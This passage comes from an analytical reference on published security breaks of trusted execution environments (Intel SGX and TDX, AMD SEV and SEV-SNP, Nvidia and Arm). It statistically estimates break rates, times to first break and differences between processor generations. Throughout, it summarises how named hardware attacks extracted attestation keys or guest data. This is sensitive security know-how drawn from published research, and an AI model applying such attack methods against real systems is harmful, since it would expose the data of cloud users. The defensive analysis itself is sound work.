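Nvidia's count of zero is weak evidence of a low break rate. A product with one break a year would still have about a 3% chance of getting through 3.4 years without any, which is why the interval extends to 1.1. The zero also depends on how TEE.fail is coded. Wombatech lists Nvidia's product beside Intel's and AMD's as a target of the recent physical attacks. But TEE.fail took the keys from the main processor and used them to make an unprotected GPU workload look protected, so the coding rules assign the break to the processor. Counting it against Nvidia as well gives 0.3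 breaks a year, with an interval from almost zero to 1.6.

The 2023 essay *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* advises against placing much trust in a TEE until attestation-breaking bugs appear only about once every three years. At least six of the SGX entries exposed attestation keys or the root key above them: SgxPectre, Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak, WireTap and the Gemini Lake extraction. That averages about one every 20 months, which is too frequent to meet the essay's standard. But the interval around that rate runs from one every nine months to one every four and a half years, so ten years of data cannot rule out a true rate that meets the standard.

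All these intervals depend on the breaks being independent. This can be checked by dividing the variance of the yearly counts by the variance expected under the Poisson model. The ratio is close to 1 for SGX, as expected, but about 2.1 for the SEV family, whose breaks come in clusters. The SEV intervals should therefore be nearly 50% wider than the table shows.

### Is the rate rising?

A Poisson regression, which fits a constant percentage growth rate to the yearly totals, gives an increase in breaks of about 16% a year from 2017 to 2026. The 95% interval is 5% to 29%, or 2% to 33% after allowing for clustering. On its own, this would be fair evidence that the rate is rising.

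The increase depends almost entirely on the first and last years. It is no longer statistically significant without 2026. If 2017 is also excluded, the totals for 2018 to 2025 are 3, 6, 6, 4, 2, 3, 4 and 7, which have no detectable slope. SGX shows no increase over the whole period. The record looks more like eight fairly stable years followed by one exceptional year than like steady growth.

How unusual 2026 was depends on what counts as one event. If the rate had stayed the same since 2018, the chance of 2026 having 11 or more of the 46 breaks would be about 0.6%. Counting DDRop and other attacks on several architectures once each reduces the 2026 total to nine and raises the probability to about 2%. Four of those nine, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, are one team's attacks on the same part of AMD's chips. Counting them as one event leaves six, and a total at least that high would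 occur by chance about one time in five. This last step makes 2026 look less unusual than it would if earlier series were merged in the same way. All three probabilities also make 2026 look somewhat more unusual than it was, because the year was chosen for testing after its count looked high.

A much longer series shows a similar plateau. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) analysed 109 security bulletins published between 2011 and 2025 for Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates programs in separate virtual machines. The number of bulletins rose sharply around the start of 2015 and has been flat since 2018. The variation in this number was close to what the Poisson model predicts, with a ratio of 1.16.

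The overall number of bulletins stayed flat while researchers moved to a new kind of flaw. All 23 bulletins on speculative execution (processors running instructions ahead of time) or microcode date from 2018 or later, and they make up almost a third of the bulletins since then. TEE breaks may well follow the same pattern, although De Gregorio's series counts advisories and the table here counts demonstrated attacks.

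De Gregorio also tested reliability-growth models, which engineers use to estimate how many faults remain in a product. The simplest assumes a fixed stock of *a* flaws, which researchers find at a rate of *b* times the number remaining. The cumulative number found by time *t* is then *N*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), a curve that flattens as the stock runs out. In other versions, discovery starts slowly, which makes the curve S-shaped. These curves fit the Qubes record well, but they predicted the following year no better than the average of the previous three. The typical error was 2.68 bulletins for the best curve and 2.67 for the average.

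The TEE record shows why such curves are risky. A flattening curve would have fitted the yearly totals for 2019 to 2023 (6, 6, 4, 2 and 3) well, suggesting that few flaws remained, but 22 of the 46 breaks came in the next three years. The stock of flaws isn't fixed, because manufacturers keep adding products and features and attackers find ways in that nobody had counted.

### The run of disclosures from October 2025 to November 2026

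Researchers made 15 attacks public in these 14 months. These attacks account for two of the leaks and 17 of the 46 data and attestation breaks. Some attacks count as more than one break because they defeat more than one architecture.

- **October 2025, Battering RAM:** a cheap interposer defeated SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.
- **October 2025, WireTap:** another interposer recovered an SGX attestation key.
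- **October 2025, AEX-NStep:** *AEX-NStep* (2025) used interrupt counting to extract information from SGX enclaves.
- **October 2025, RMPocalypse:** a single eight-byte write during start-up voided SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees, according to *RMPocalypse*, and AMD has released fixes, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.
- **October 2025, TEE.fail:** an interposer extracted attestation keys from servers with DDR5 memory.
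- **January 2026, StackWarp:** a malicious hypervisor could shift the stack pointer, which tracks a program's working data, inside an SEV-SNP guest.
- **March 2026, Gemini Lake root key:** a researcher extracted a root SGX key from low-power consumer chips.
- **April 2026, TDXRay:** the host reconstructed chatbot prompts from memory-access traces.
- **April 2026, Fabricked:** the attacker misdirected memory traffic during start-up to read SEV-SNP guests and forge reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
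- **May 2026, BreakFAST:** the same ETH Zurich team corrupted the exchanges between AMD's security processor and memory.
- **May 2026, Milan root seed:** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which third-generation EPYC chips derive their attestation keys.
- **2026, Staleus:** this is another attack in the ETH Zurich series.
- **September 2026, DDRop:** an interposer discarded writes to memory and defeated TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP.
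- **November 2026, Mior:** the latest attack in the series, *Mior* (2026), diverted the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controlled.
- **November 2026, Skyfall:** privileged software recovered SEV-SNP guest data left in the processor's cache, as *SKYFALL* describes.

### What else could produce the rise

A count of breaks reflects both how many flaws exist and how hard people look for them. If twice as many researchers examine the same chip, the count will probably rise even though the chip is no weaker. The ideal measure would divide the count by the effort spent attacking each product, including failed attempts, but researchers seldom publish failures and nobody records the hours.

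The growth of the research field is a rough substitute for a yearly count of breaks. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviews 83 papers on side-channel techniques from eight leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. It describes the field's growth as exceptional, and its sample contains more papers from recent years. Only nine of the papers tested a TEE, while 65 tested at least one Intel processor. The papers contain 218 attacks, so counting attacks instead of papers would more than double the total.

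These figures suggest that effort has grown, but they cannot be used to correct the TEE rates. Fayolle and colleagues excluded papers that dealt only with speculative execution attacks, which include Foreshadow and several other major SGX breaks. Their sample also ends before the run of breaks that most needs explaining.

Shared tools make new attacks easier to develop. *SEV-Step* (2023) combined single-stepping, page-fault tracking and cache attacks in one reusable framework for SEV. It was meant to help build a research community like the one around SGX-Step, an earlier tool for SGX. The Skyfall team artificially paused its test machine when a disk-encryption key was exposed, and said that a real attacker could use SEV-Step to reach the same point, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Tools for physical attacks are being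 shared too. DDRop's interposer costs less than $200 to build, and its developers are releasing the board designs, firmware and attack code. Some future breaks that use these tools will reflect an easier search rather than a new weakness.

ETH Zurich researchers took part in six of the eight SEV entries for 2026: the four interconnect attacks, Skyfall and DDRop. They were also behind Heckler, WeSee and RMPocalypse in the two years before. A team that has learned how AMD's chips start up can find the next flaw there much faster than a newcomer. These breaks are still real. Mior's discoverers, for instance, say it is a separate flaw from Fabricked and unrelated to Fabricked's fix. But how often such breaks appear depends on the team's interests and funding as well as on AMD's designs, and nobody knows how many similar flaws an equally experienced team would find in TDX.

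Conference calendars affect when attacks become public. Researchers often publish an attack shortly before presenting it, or on a date agreed with the manufacturer for the release of fixes. SecurityWeek reported TDXdown and CounterSEVeillance, attacks on two different vendors' products, in the same article on 15 October 2024. The 14-month run also includes two autumn conference seasons. The contrast is much weaker over equal periods, with 11 breaks in the 12 months to November 2026 and eight in the 12 months before that. Dating attacks by conference would also distort the count, since Skyfall became public in November 2026 but its conference is in 2027.

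Researchers' targets also change over time. SGX accounts for half of the 24 breaks up to 2023, but only four of the 22 since. Cloud providers have moved to confidential virtual machines, and researchers appear to have followed. Physical attacks on memory became popular at about the same time. Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop account for eight of the 17 entries in the recent run. Vendors had excluded such attacks from their promises for years, so the underlying weakness was older than the disclosures. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) traces its attack to the choice to encrypt large memories without checking that the contents are current.

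### Has AI-assisted search changed the rate?

AI-assisted search increased the number of flaws found in ordinary software in 2026, and it could do the same for TEEs. Public evidence that it has already done so for processors and their firmware is lacking. The 2026 disclosures do not show whether it has, because most came from academic groups that had been publishing similar attacks for years.

Any effect would also appear late in a count based on publication dates. Intel learned of ÆPIC Leak in December 2021 and the public in August 2022, according to the timeline in *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the *SGX.Fail* project's website. The TDXRay team waited about five months to publish. AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. Many flaws found with the AI models of late 2026 would therefore enter the record only in 2027.

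AI will probably help more with finding some kinds of flaw than others. Intel publishes source code for the software module that manages TDX, and AMD has published source code for its SEV firmware, so a model can search both for errors as it does other programs. Finding undocumented behaviour inside a processor requires experiments on real machines, and AI agents can run these experiments but can't do without them. Interposer attacks still need someone to build and install a device.

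If AI were driving discovery, firmware and start-up flaws should increase faster than physical attacks, and more of them should come from manufacturers and people new to the field. Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior fit the predicted rise in firmware and start-up flaws, but all three come from one established team. An analyst could track this by adding an eighth field to the catalogue for how the discoverers say they found each flaw.

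## Measuring the time from release to first break

A yearly rate averages over a product's whole life, but someone about to deploy a new processor also wants to know how long it will probably last before the first break. In the public record, that time ranges from about one month to almost five years. Much of the spread comes from the choice of start date and the kind of break counted.

### Which date to start from

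CacheWarp, a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, became public on 14 November 2023, according to The Hacker News' *CacheWarp Attack* (2023). That was 46 months after AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP and about 28 months after the first SEV-SNP processors shipped. It was probably less than a year after Google's cloud began offering SEV-SNP machines, since the references in *Heckler* (2024) date Google's announcement to 2023.

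First shipment is the best default starting date because from then on anyone with enough money can buy the hardware and attack it. Counting from the announcement adds a period in which outsiders could study the design on paper but had no chip to test. Counting from cloud availability suits a customer who wants to know how long rented machines stayed safe, but the result depends on when each provider began offering the hardware.

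Even shipment dates can be disputed. Intel lent the Heckler researchers pre-production TDX machines, so they could start work before the launch. Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, note that Intel put TDX into only some fourth-generation Xeon models and planned general availability for a later generation. Measuring from general availability instead of first shipment would shorten every TDX interval.

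Many sources give only the year of a launch, so the intervals below start in July of that year, as do the exposure times used for the yearly rates. Each interval may be off by up to six months. Arm CCA is the exception, because we know the month when Microsoft's first servers with it went live.

### The first break of each kind

The table gives the months from first shipment to publication of the first attack. If that attack was physical, the table also gives the first attack that needed only privileged software.

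| Architecture and start | First access-pattern leak | First data break | First attestation break |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, 2015 | Page-table attack, 2015: about 0 | SgxPectre, early 2018: 31 | Foreshadow, August 2018: 37 |
| SEV, 2017 | CipherLeaks, August 2021: 49 | SEVered, May 2018: 10 | Endorsement-key extraction, August 2019: 25 |
| SEV-SNP, 2021 | CipherLeaks, August 2021: 1 | Voltage glitch, August 2021: 1; by software, CacheWarp, November 2023: 28 | Voltage glitch, August 2021: 1; by software, Fabricked, April 2026 at the latest: 57 |
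| TDX, 2023 | TDXdown, October 2024: 15 | Heckler, April 2024: 9 | TEE.fail, October 2025: 27; by software, none after 40 |
| Nvidia confidential GPU, 2023 | None after 40 | None after 40 | None after 40 |
| Arm CCA, November 2025 | None after 12 | None after 12 | None after 12 |

**Access-pattern leaks.** SGX had essentially no leak-free period. The operating system controls the page tables, which map a program's memory, and can use them to learn in detail which parts of an enclave's code run. *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) cites a 2015 paper by Xu, Cui and Peinado for this leak. Counting from the cache attacks of 2017, which are often taken as the first leaks from SGX, would instead give an interval of about two years.

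The 49 months for SEV are the longest interval in the table and the least informative. Attackers could read SEV memory outright by 2018, so they had little reason to publish anything milder. *CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) notes that AMD had also acknowledged that well-known cache attacks work against every version of SEV. CipherLeaks appeared just as SEV-SNP reached the market. Tenable's *CVE-2020-12966*, dated February 2022, appears to describe the same leak and lists SEV-SNP as affected. Relying on CVE dates would have added six months to the interval.

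TDXdown defeated the defence against single-stepping that Intel had built into TDX. The researchers caused the defence to measure elapsed time incorrectly, which let them single-step a protected virtual machine. They also found that the defence leaked the number of instructions executed. With these two techniques they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries. Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) dates the paper to 8 October 2024.

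**Data breaks.** SgxPectre used speculative execution to read secrets from SGX enclaves. SEVered let a malicious hypervisor swap memory pages beneath a running virtual machine, so that the machine's web server sent out protected data as plain text. Heckler injected false interrupts into virtual machines to get past login checks. It was the first data break of TDX and came out half a year before TDXdown, the first published leak. Counting TDXdown as the first break would overstate the time from release by two-thirds.

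The first data break of SEV-SNP was a physical attack. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, briefly lowered the supply voltage of AMD's security processor as it started up. The resulting error let them run their own firmware, with which they could decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The equipment cost about $42, and the attack worked on all three processor generations that supported any form of SEV at the time.

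CacheWarp needed no physical access. It made a virtual machine lose selected changes to its memory and continue with outdated values. Zhang and colleagues used this to recover an RSA private key within six seconds, log in to a server without a password and gain administrator rights. They ran only the RSA attack on SEV-SNP and developed the others on the older SEV-ES, where reliable stepping is easier. They argue that the others would also work on SEV-SNP because the underlying flaw is the same.

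**Attestation breaks.** Foreshadow extracted Intel's attestation keys through the processor's innermost cache. CERT.dk's *CVE-2018-3615 (GCVE-0-2018-3615)* (2018) records its publication on 14 August 2018. SgxPectre could count as the first attestation break instead, because later versions of its paper also report stolen attestation keys. Using it could shorten the interval by a month or two.

Researchers extracted keys from AMD's SEV twice in 2019. In June, a Google researcher recovered a platform's private key by sending malformed values to its key-exchange procedure, as AnandTech's *Vulnerability in AMD’s Secure Encrypted Virtualization for EPYC* explains. In August, another team used firmware bugs to extract the chip endorsement key, which is used to authenticate the processor. Buhren and Krachenfels note that nobody could revoke that key, so an update could not fix the problem once an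 attacker had it.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to fix this weakness. Its endorsement key depends on the firmware version, so a key stolen from an old version should be useless after an update. The voltage attack defeated this scheme in August 2021 by extracting the secrets from which the chip derives its keys. An attacker could then calculate valid keys for any firmware version and use them later without touching the target machine.

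Attacks that required less physical effort took longer to appear. BadRAM, published in late 2024 and described in Wilke's dissertation, forged SEV-SNP attestation reports after brief access to the memory modules. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) had shown by April 2026 that software alone was enough. Only a physical attack, TEE.fail, has so far extracted TDX's attestation keys.

Across all types of attacker, the first data breaks of the four processor designs came 1, 9, 10 and 31 months after release, and the first attestation breaks came after 1, 25, 27 and 37 months. The type of attacker matters most for SEV-SNP, where an attestation break took one month with physical access and up to 57 months without it. A cloud customer who trusts the provider's building can reasonably use the longer figure, but an inspector checking a state's own data centre should use the shorter one.

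### Products that nobody has broken yet

Nvidia's confidential GPUs and Arm CCA have no interval because nobody has clearly broken them. Leaving them out of an average would make the typical lifetime look too short, because only the products that failed would be counted. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the time to first break is unknown but longer than the time observed so far.

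The standard way to include censored products is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It calculates the share of products still unbroken after *t* months as

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*),

where the product runs over every time up to *t* at which something broke. At each of those times, *dᵢ* is the number of products broken and *nᵢ* is the number that were still unbroken and under observation just before. An unbroken product counts in *nᵢ* for as long as anyone has observed it, and then drops out without counting as a failure.

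Software-only attestation breaks are a useful example because three of the six architectures have not had one. CCA leaves the calculation after 12 months without such a break, and TDX and Nvidia leave after 40.

- At 25 months SEV is the first to fail, with five products under observation, so the unbroken share falls to 4/5, or 80%.
- At 37 months SGX fails, with four under observation, and the share falls to 80% × 3/4, or 60%.
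- At 57 months SEV-SNP fails. It is the only product left under observation, so the share falls to zero.

The estimated median time to first break, by which half the products have been broken, is 57 months. Dropping the three unbroken products would give 37 months, the middle of the three observed intervals. The 57-month estimate is less biased but still very uncertain because it depends on a single product.

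An average of the observed breaks will tend to make newer designs seem to fail faster, because products launched since 2023 can contribute only short intervals or censored ones. TDX, for example, has been on sale for about 40 months, so no break of it can yet have taken longer than that. The data breaks in the table are less affected, because all four processor designs have already had one.

The estimator also assumes that products drop out for reasons unrelated to their security, and that they fail independently. Neither assumption fully holds here. CCA's 12 months include little real exposure, because outsiders have hardly been able to test it. TDX isn't independent of SGX, because an SGX enclave signs TDX's attestation reports.

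### Flaws found before or around release

A flaw found before release does not count as a break of the product if the manufacturer fixes it before the first sale, because no customer was exposed. A flaw that is public before release and still present at release, such as the page-table attack on SGX, should count as a break at month zero.

A vendor can also acknowledge a flaw long before anyone demonstrates an attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* exploits an error in the way AMD's Milan chips decrypt their firmware. AMD had mentioned the error in a 2021 security bulletin but gave no technical details, and outsiders did not know whether it could be exploited. The researchers reconstructed it and published a working attack in May 2026. Under the coding rules, the break dates from 2026, but capable attackers had a useful hint almost five years earlier.

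The best evidence on early flaws comes from three reviews that Google did with the manufacturers' cooperation. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) examined SEV-SNP on Milan chips. Aktas and colleagues examined TDX 1.0 before its release. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* examined TDX again when version 1.5 was already in use.

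| | SEV-SNP | TDX 1.0 | TDX 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of work | 2021 to 2022 | Nine months in 2022 | April to September 2025 |
| Published | May 2022 | April 2023 | February 2026 |
| Access | Source code and production chips | Source code and design documents, but no test machines or microcode | Updated source code and a working TDX machine |
| Main methods | Code review, automated tests with malformed inputs, hardware tests | Code and design review, simulation | Code review, experiments on live hardware, AI tools |
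| Findings | 19 issues | 10 confirmed issues and 5 precautionary changes | 5 vulnerabilities and 35 lesser points |

Forshaw (2022) reported 19 issues in SEV-SNP, ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption in the firmware. Some led to working attacks. Cohen and colleagues used a plug-in device to imitate a malicious peripheral and found that the firmware would accept the device's memory as its own protected storage. This let them switch on a guest's debug mode, which exposes the guest's contents. They reported that AMD had fixed all applicable issues before publication.

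Milan chips had been on sale for about 10 months by then. The catalogue leaves out audit findings that have no named attack, but counting this finding would cut the time to the first non-invasive data break of SEV-SNP from 28 months to 10.

The team that reviewed TDX 1.0 started with 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten issues. The most serious, which Intel rated 9.3 out of 10, was an error in the code that prepares TDX for use. As this code returned control to the host, the host could briefly run its own instructions with the highest privileges. Intel fixed nine of the issues in its code and addressed the tenth in its guidance for firmware writers. None received a CVE because Intel dealt with them all before the product release. Only two were memory errors of the kind that safer programming languages prevent, and most were logic errors in a very complex system.

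*Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) reports more than 30 CVEs and confirmed issues across these two reviews. The published reports give 19 and 10, so the larger figure presumably includes some of the precautionary changes or counts some CVEs separately. Cohen and Eads also predicted a "long tail of issues" because the technology is complex.

The TDX 1.5 review supports that prediction. The new version added 34,862 lines of code, largely so that a protected virtual machine could move between servers while running. One vulnerability allowed a hypervisor to take over a protected machine completely, and four leaked confidential memory from the module that manages TDX. All five were in the production release at the time. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* also mentions 35 other weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. A separate review by Microsoft and Intel found at least six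 vulnerabilities in the same version. TDX had passed a demanding review before launch, but about two years later it contained a vulnerability that allowed a complete compromise. Measuring from the architecture's launch doesn't account for how much of its code is newer.

### Did the reviews delay outside attackers?

The intervals do not show whether a security review delays the first break, because nobody can observe how long SEV-SNP or TDX would have lasted without one. The first outside software break of SEV-SNP came after 28 months, compared with 10 for plain SEV, and the review may have contributed to the difference. But SEV-SNP was also a stronger design, and TDX had its first data break after only nine months despite a review before launch.

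The attackers' routes are more informative. Aktas and colleagues did not review the Linux kernel inside a protected machine, where Heckler's interrupts took effect. They had no TDX machine to test, so they also left out attacks that use malicious hardware, as TEE.fail does. The early breaks of TDX therefore largely avoided the code they had reviewed. One would expect this if the reviews removed many of the easier flaws in that code and attackers went elsewhere.

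CacheWarp shows that a review can wrongly rule out an attack within its scope. About 18 months before CacheWarp became public, Cohen and colleagues at Google considered whether a hypervisor could use a particular processor instruction to discard recent changes to memory. They tested it, saw that the changes survived, and concluded that the instruction did not behave as AMD's manual described, at least with SEV-SNP enabled. Zhang and colleagues later explained that AMD's chips replace the instruction with a harmless one by default, but that a hypervisor can turn the replacement off. Google's team presumably tested only the default setting.

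The reviews probably delayed some kinds of break without delaying the first break overall. They may also have helped later attackers a little, because Intel published the source code of the TDX components that Google had examined, though that code helps other defenders too.

### Is there a honeymoon period?

Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith studied the early life of popular software in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010). They found that a new product often has a quiet period before anyone reports its first vulnerability, and that later ones follow more quickly. They called this the honeymoon effect and attributed it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new system, rather than to the quality of its code. They also found that reused older code contributes heavily to early vulnerabilities, since attackers may already know it.

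If there is a honeymoon effect, the time from release to the first break should be longer than the time from the first break to the second. The table combines data and attestation breaks.

| Architecture | Release to first break (months) | First to second break (months) | Honeymoon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 31 | 6 | Yes |
| SEV | 10 | 13 | No |
| SEV-SNP, all attackers | 1 | 27 | No |
| SEV-SNP, software attackers only | 28 | 5 | Yes |
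| TDX | 9 | 18 | No |

SGX had a clear honeymoon period, SEV and TDX had none, and the result for SEV-SNP depends on whether physical attacks count. Four architectures are too few for a firm conclusion, and moving the launch date by a few months could reverse the result for SEV.

Even so, the pattern fits Clark and colleagues' explanation. SGX was the first design of its kind to be studied closely, so researchers had to develop their methods on it and could then apply them to its successors. Zhang told The Hacker News that the CacheWarp team had drawn on experience from earlier attacks on Intel's technology. The voltage attack fits the finding about reused code, because Buhren and Krachenfels saw the same basic start-up procedure in the security processors of all three chip generations. A future TEE from an established manufacturer is therefore unlikely to go unbroken for two and a half years,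 as SGX did. A design with little in common with existing ones might have a longer honeymoon, but only because attackers would lack experience with it.

### Embargoes make every public date late

An embargo is the period between researchers' private report to a manufacturer and the agreed publication date. During an embargo, the researchers and the manufacturer know that the product is broken, but its users don't. The table shows how long the embargo lasted for six attacks, and the time from the product's release to the private report.

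| Attack | Reported to the manufacturer | Made public | Embargo (months) | Release to private report (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | January 2018 | August 2018 | 7 | 30 |
| CacheWarp | April 2023 | November 2023 | 7 | 21 |
| TDXdown | October 2023 | October 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| TEE.fail | April to August 2025 | October 2025 | 2 to 6 | 21 to 25 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 | 49 |
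| Milan root seed | January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 | 54 |

The dates for TEE.fail come from CyberInsider and from AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). CyberInsider reported that the team notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia at different times. The dates for Fabricked come from Uko at Tom's Hardware. The Milan attack had two parts, and the researchers did not report the part that extracts the secret until April 2026, about a month before publication.

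A typical embargo lasted about half a year. Measuring to the date a flaw was reported to the vendor, instead of the date it was published, matters most for products that were broken early. TDXdown appeared 15 months after the release of TDX, but Wilke and colleagues had reported the flaw to Intel about three months after the release. For most of TDX's first year on sale, Intel knew of a way around one of its defences that customers could not have known about. The researchers discovered the flaw even earlier, since they had to confirm it and build a demonstration before reporting it.

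Embargoes also affect the products that still appear unbroken. If researchers had found a serious flaw in Nvidia's GPUs in the summer of 2026, the public might well have been unaware of it at the end of November. The observation period for unbroken products should therefore end about six months before the count date, which reduces Nvidia's 40 months to about 34 and CCA's 12 to about six.

For a user who fears an intelligence service, the time from release to first publication is only an upper limit on how long a product was safe, because such an attacker could find a flaw before its embargo ends. Two groups discovered Foreshadow independently, and the second reported it on 23 January 2018, during the first group's embargo. An intelligence service could have found it in the same period and would have had no reason to tell Intel.

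## Comparing generations: fewer flaws or different ones

Manufacturers usually respond to a serious break by changing later chips, so a new generation resists many of the attacks that broke earlier ones, but it may not contain fewer flaws. Fewer known attacks work on Intel's newer SGX processors than on its older ones, but most of that difference disappears after adjusting for how long each has been on sale. Across all architectures, most breaks since 2024 exploit parts of the system that researchers had rarely attacked before.

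### Twelve attacks on eight Intel families

The best evidence on individual generations is a table in *SGX.Fail* that covers 12 attacks and eight families of Intel processors. Two of the attacks, VoltPillager and frequency throttling, are outside Intel's threat model, and the survey does not record which families they affect. The counts below are based on the other ten and include Downfall on Skylake, for which the survey lists no fix because Intel no longer supported the chip.

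| Family | Launch year in the survey | Attacks that work on it | Years on sale to 2023 | Attacks per year | Of these, published 2018–2020 | Of these, published 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake | 2015 | 9 | 8 | 1.1 | 7 | 2 |
| Kaby Lake | 2016 | 9 | 7 | 1.3 | 7 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake | 2017 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | 2018 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Whiskey Lake | 2019 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 2 |
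| Comet Lake | 2020 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Ice Lake | 2021 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Rocket Lake | 2021 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

The fall in attack counts from nine for Skylake to three for Rocket Lake doesn't by itself show improvement, because by 2023 Skylake had been on sale for eight years and Rocket Lake for only two. Skylake had 1.1 attacks per year on sale and Rocket Lake had 1.5, with higher rates for several families in between.

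The survey's launch years for Comet Lake (2020) and Ice Lake (2021) look too late, because it lists fixes for both from the last quarter of 2019. If both were on sale by 2019, each had about 1.25 attacks a year, and the rates for all eight families lie between 1.1 and 2.0, still with no sign of a decline. Leaving out PLATYPUS, which the coding rules treat as a leak, lowers every family's count by one except Rocket Lake's, so Rocket Lake, the newest family, looks slightly worse by comparison.

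Dividing by years on sale is a crude correction because researchers did not find these flaws evenly over each product's life. Seven of the ten attacks came out between 2018 and 2020, before Rocket Lake's launch, so the last two columns of the table separate the attacks by date.

None of the seven earlier attacks works on Rocket Lake. Intel knew about those flaws before it shipped the chip, so this is good evidence that it can keep known flaws out of a new product. The attacks from 2022 and 2023 are a better test of how many unknown flaws remained, because all eight families were already on sale when those attacks appeared. Each of the six older families is vulnerable to two of these attacks, and each of the two newest is vulnerable to three. Three attacks are far too few to show that the newer designs were worse, but they give no reason to think the newer designs were better.

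### Inherited flaws and new ones

Nine of the ten attacks work on Skylake, the first family to support SGX. Two of those nine, MMIO Stale Data and Downfall, also work on every later family in the table. The flaws behind them had therefore been in Intel's products since 2015 and became public seven and eight years later, respectively.

Unlike the other flaws, ÆPIC Leak affects only Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, where it exposed enclave memory and the contents of processor registers. Replacing a Skylake machine with a Rocket Lake one in 2021 removed seven flaws, kept two that were not yet public and added ÆPIC Leak.

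The count of one new flaw against nine old ones probably understates how many flaws newer designs introduce, because researchers had eight years to find flaws that began with Skylake but at most four to find any that began with Ice Lake.

Many of the ten attacks also exploit the same weakness. The processor leaves data in small internal buffers that several programs share, and an attacker can read it. The RIDL family of attacks, CrossTalk, MMIO Stale Data and ÆPIC Leak all do this with different buffers. Van Schaik and colleagues note that an earlier academic design, Sanctum, had proposed clearing and dividing up shared resources in general, but that Intel instead released updates as each problem appeared. As a result, some chips were only partly repaired. The survey marks Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake as open to the RIDL family through only two variants.

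A generation with few known flaws can still have a serious one. In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues tested the defences of Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its users' contracts private. They joined the network with a server from Rocket Lake, the family with the fewest known flaws, and extracted a seed that all the network's enclaves shared. They could use it to decrypt the private state of every contract on the network, although they tested this only on their own transactions.

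No equivalent table exists for AMD, and building one would be difficult because researchers often have only one or two suitable machines. An empty cell would often mean that nobody had tried the attack on that generation. Mior, for example, was tested on a single Zen 5 chip. The Hacker News reports that the researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no way to change the start-up firmware on those machines.

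### Comparing architectures by class of flaw

The next table sorts the 46 data and attestation breaks in the catalogue by the part of the system the attacker exploited. The classes are this reference's own, and a few attacks could fit more than one.

| Class | SGX | SEV and SEV-ES | SEV-SNP | TDX | All, to 2023 | All, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor internals (speculation, leftover data, cache or stack handling) | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
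| Hypervisor's control of guest memory and registers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Voltage | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| False interrupts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Firmware, microcode, start-up and root keys | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Memory bus and memory modules | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** | **17** | **3** | **24** | **22** |

False interrupts, firmware and the memory bus account for 20 of the 22 breaks since the start of 2024, compared with two of the 24 before that. This shift would remain even if some breaks were reclassified. It is smaller if each attack counts once, since the nine memory bus entries come from only five attacks. One team at ETH Zurich also found five of the eight recent firmware and start-up flaws.

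If an attack class has no recent entries, vendors may have fixed the flaws, or researchers may have lost interest. It is unclear which explanation applies to voltage attacks. Intel disabled the software controls that Plundervolt used, but VoltPillager showed that someone with access to the board could achieve much the same effect from outside the chip. Nobody has shown that newer server processors resist this kind of attack.

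TDX's zero in the firmware row needs similar care, because the catalogue leaves out the serious faults that Google's reviewers found in TDX firmware. Outsiders can also study AMD's start-up process more easily than Intel's. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how both manufacturers check the interconnect, the network that carries data between parts of a processor. They dropped Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, and continued with AMD, which publishes documentation and reference code. AMD's openness therefore accounts for part of its higher count.

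Some of the difference comes from design. AMD's guarantees rest on a separate security processor, while those of TDX and Arm CCA do not. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) therefore concludes that its attack applies to neither. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) is more cautious about ruling out its own attack on them. Intel and Arm also have internal networks and co-processors, which nobody has fully studied for similar flaws.

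### What SEV-ES and SEV-SNP closed

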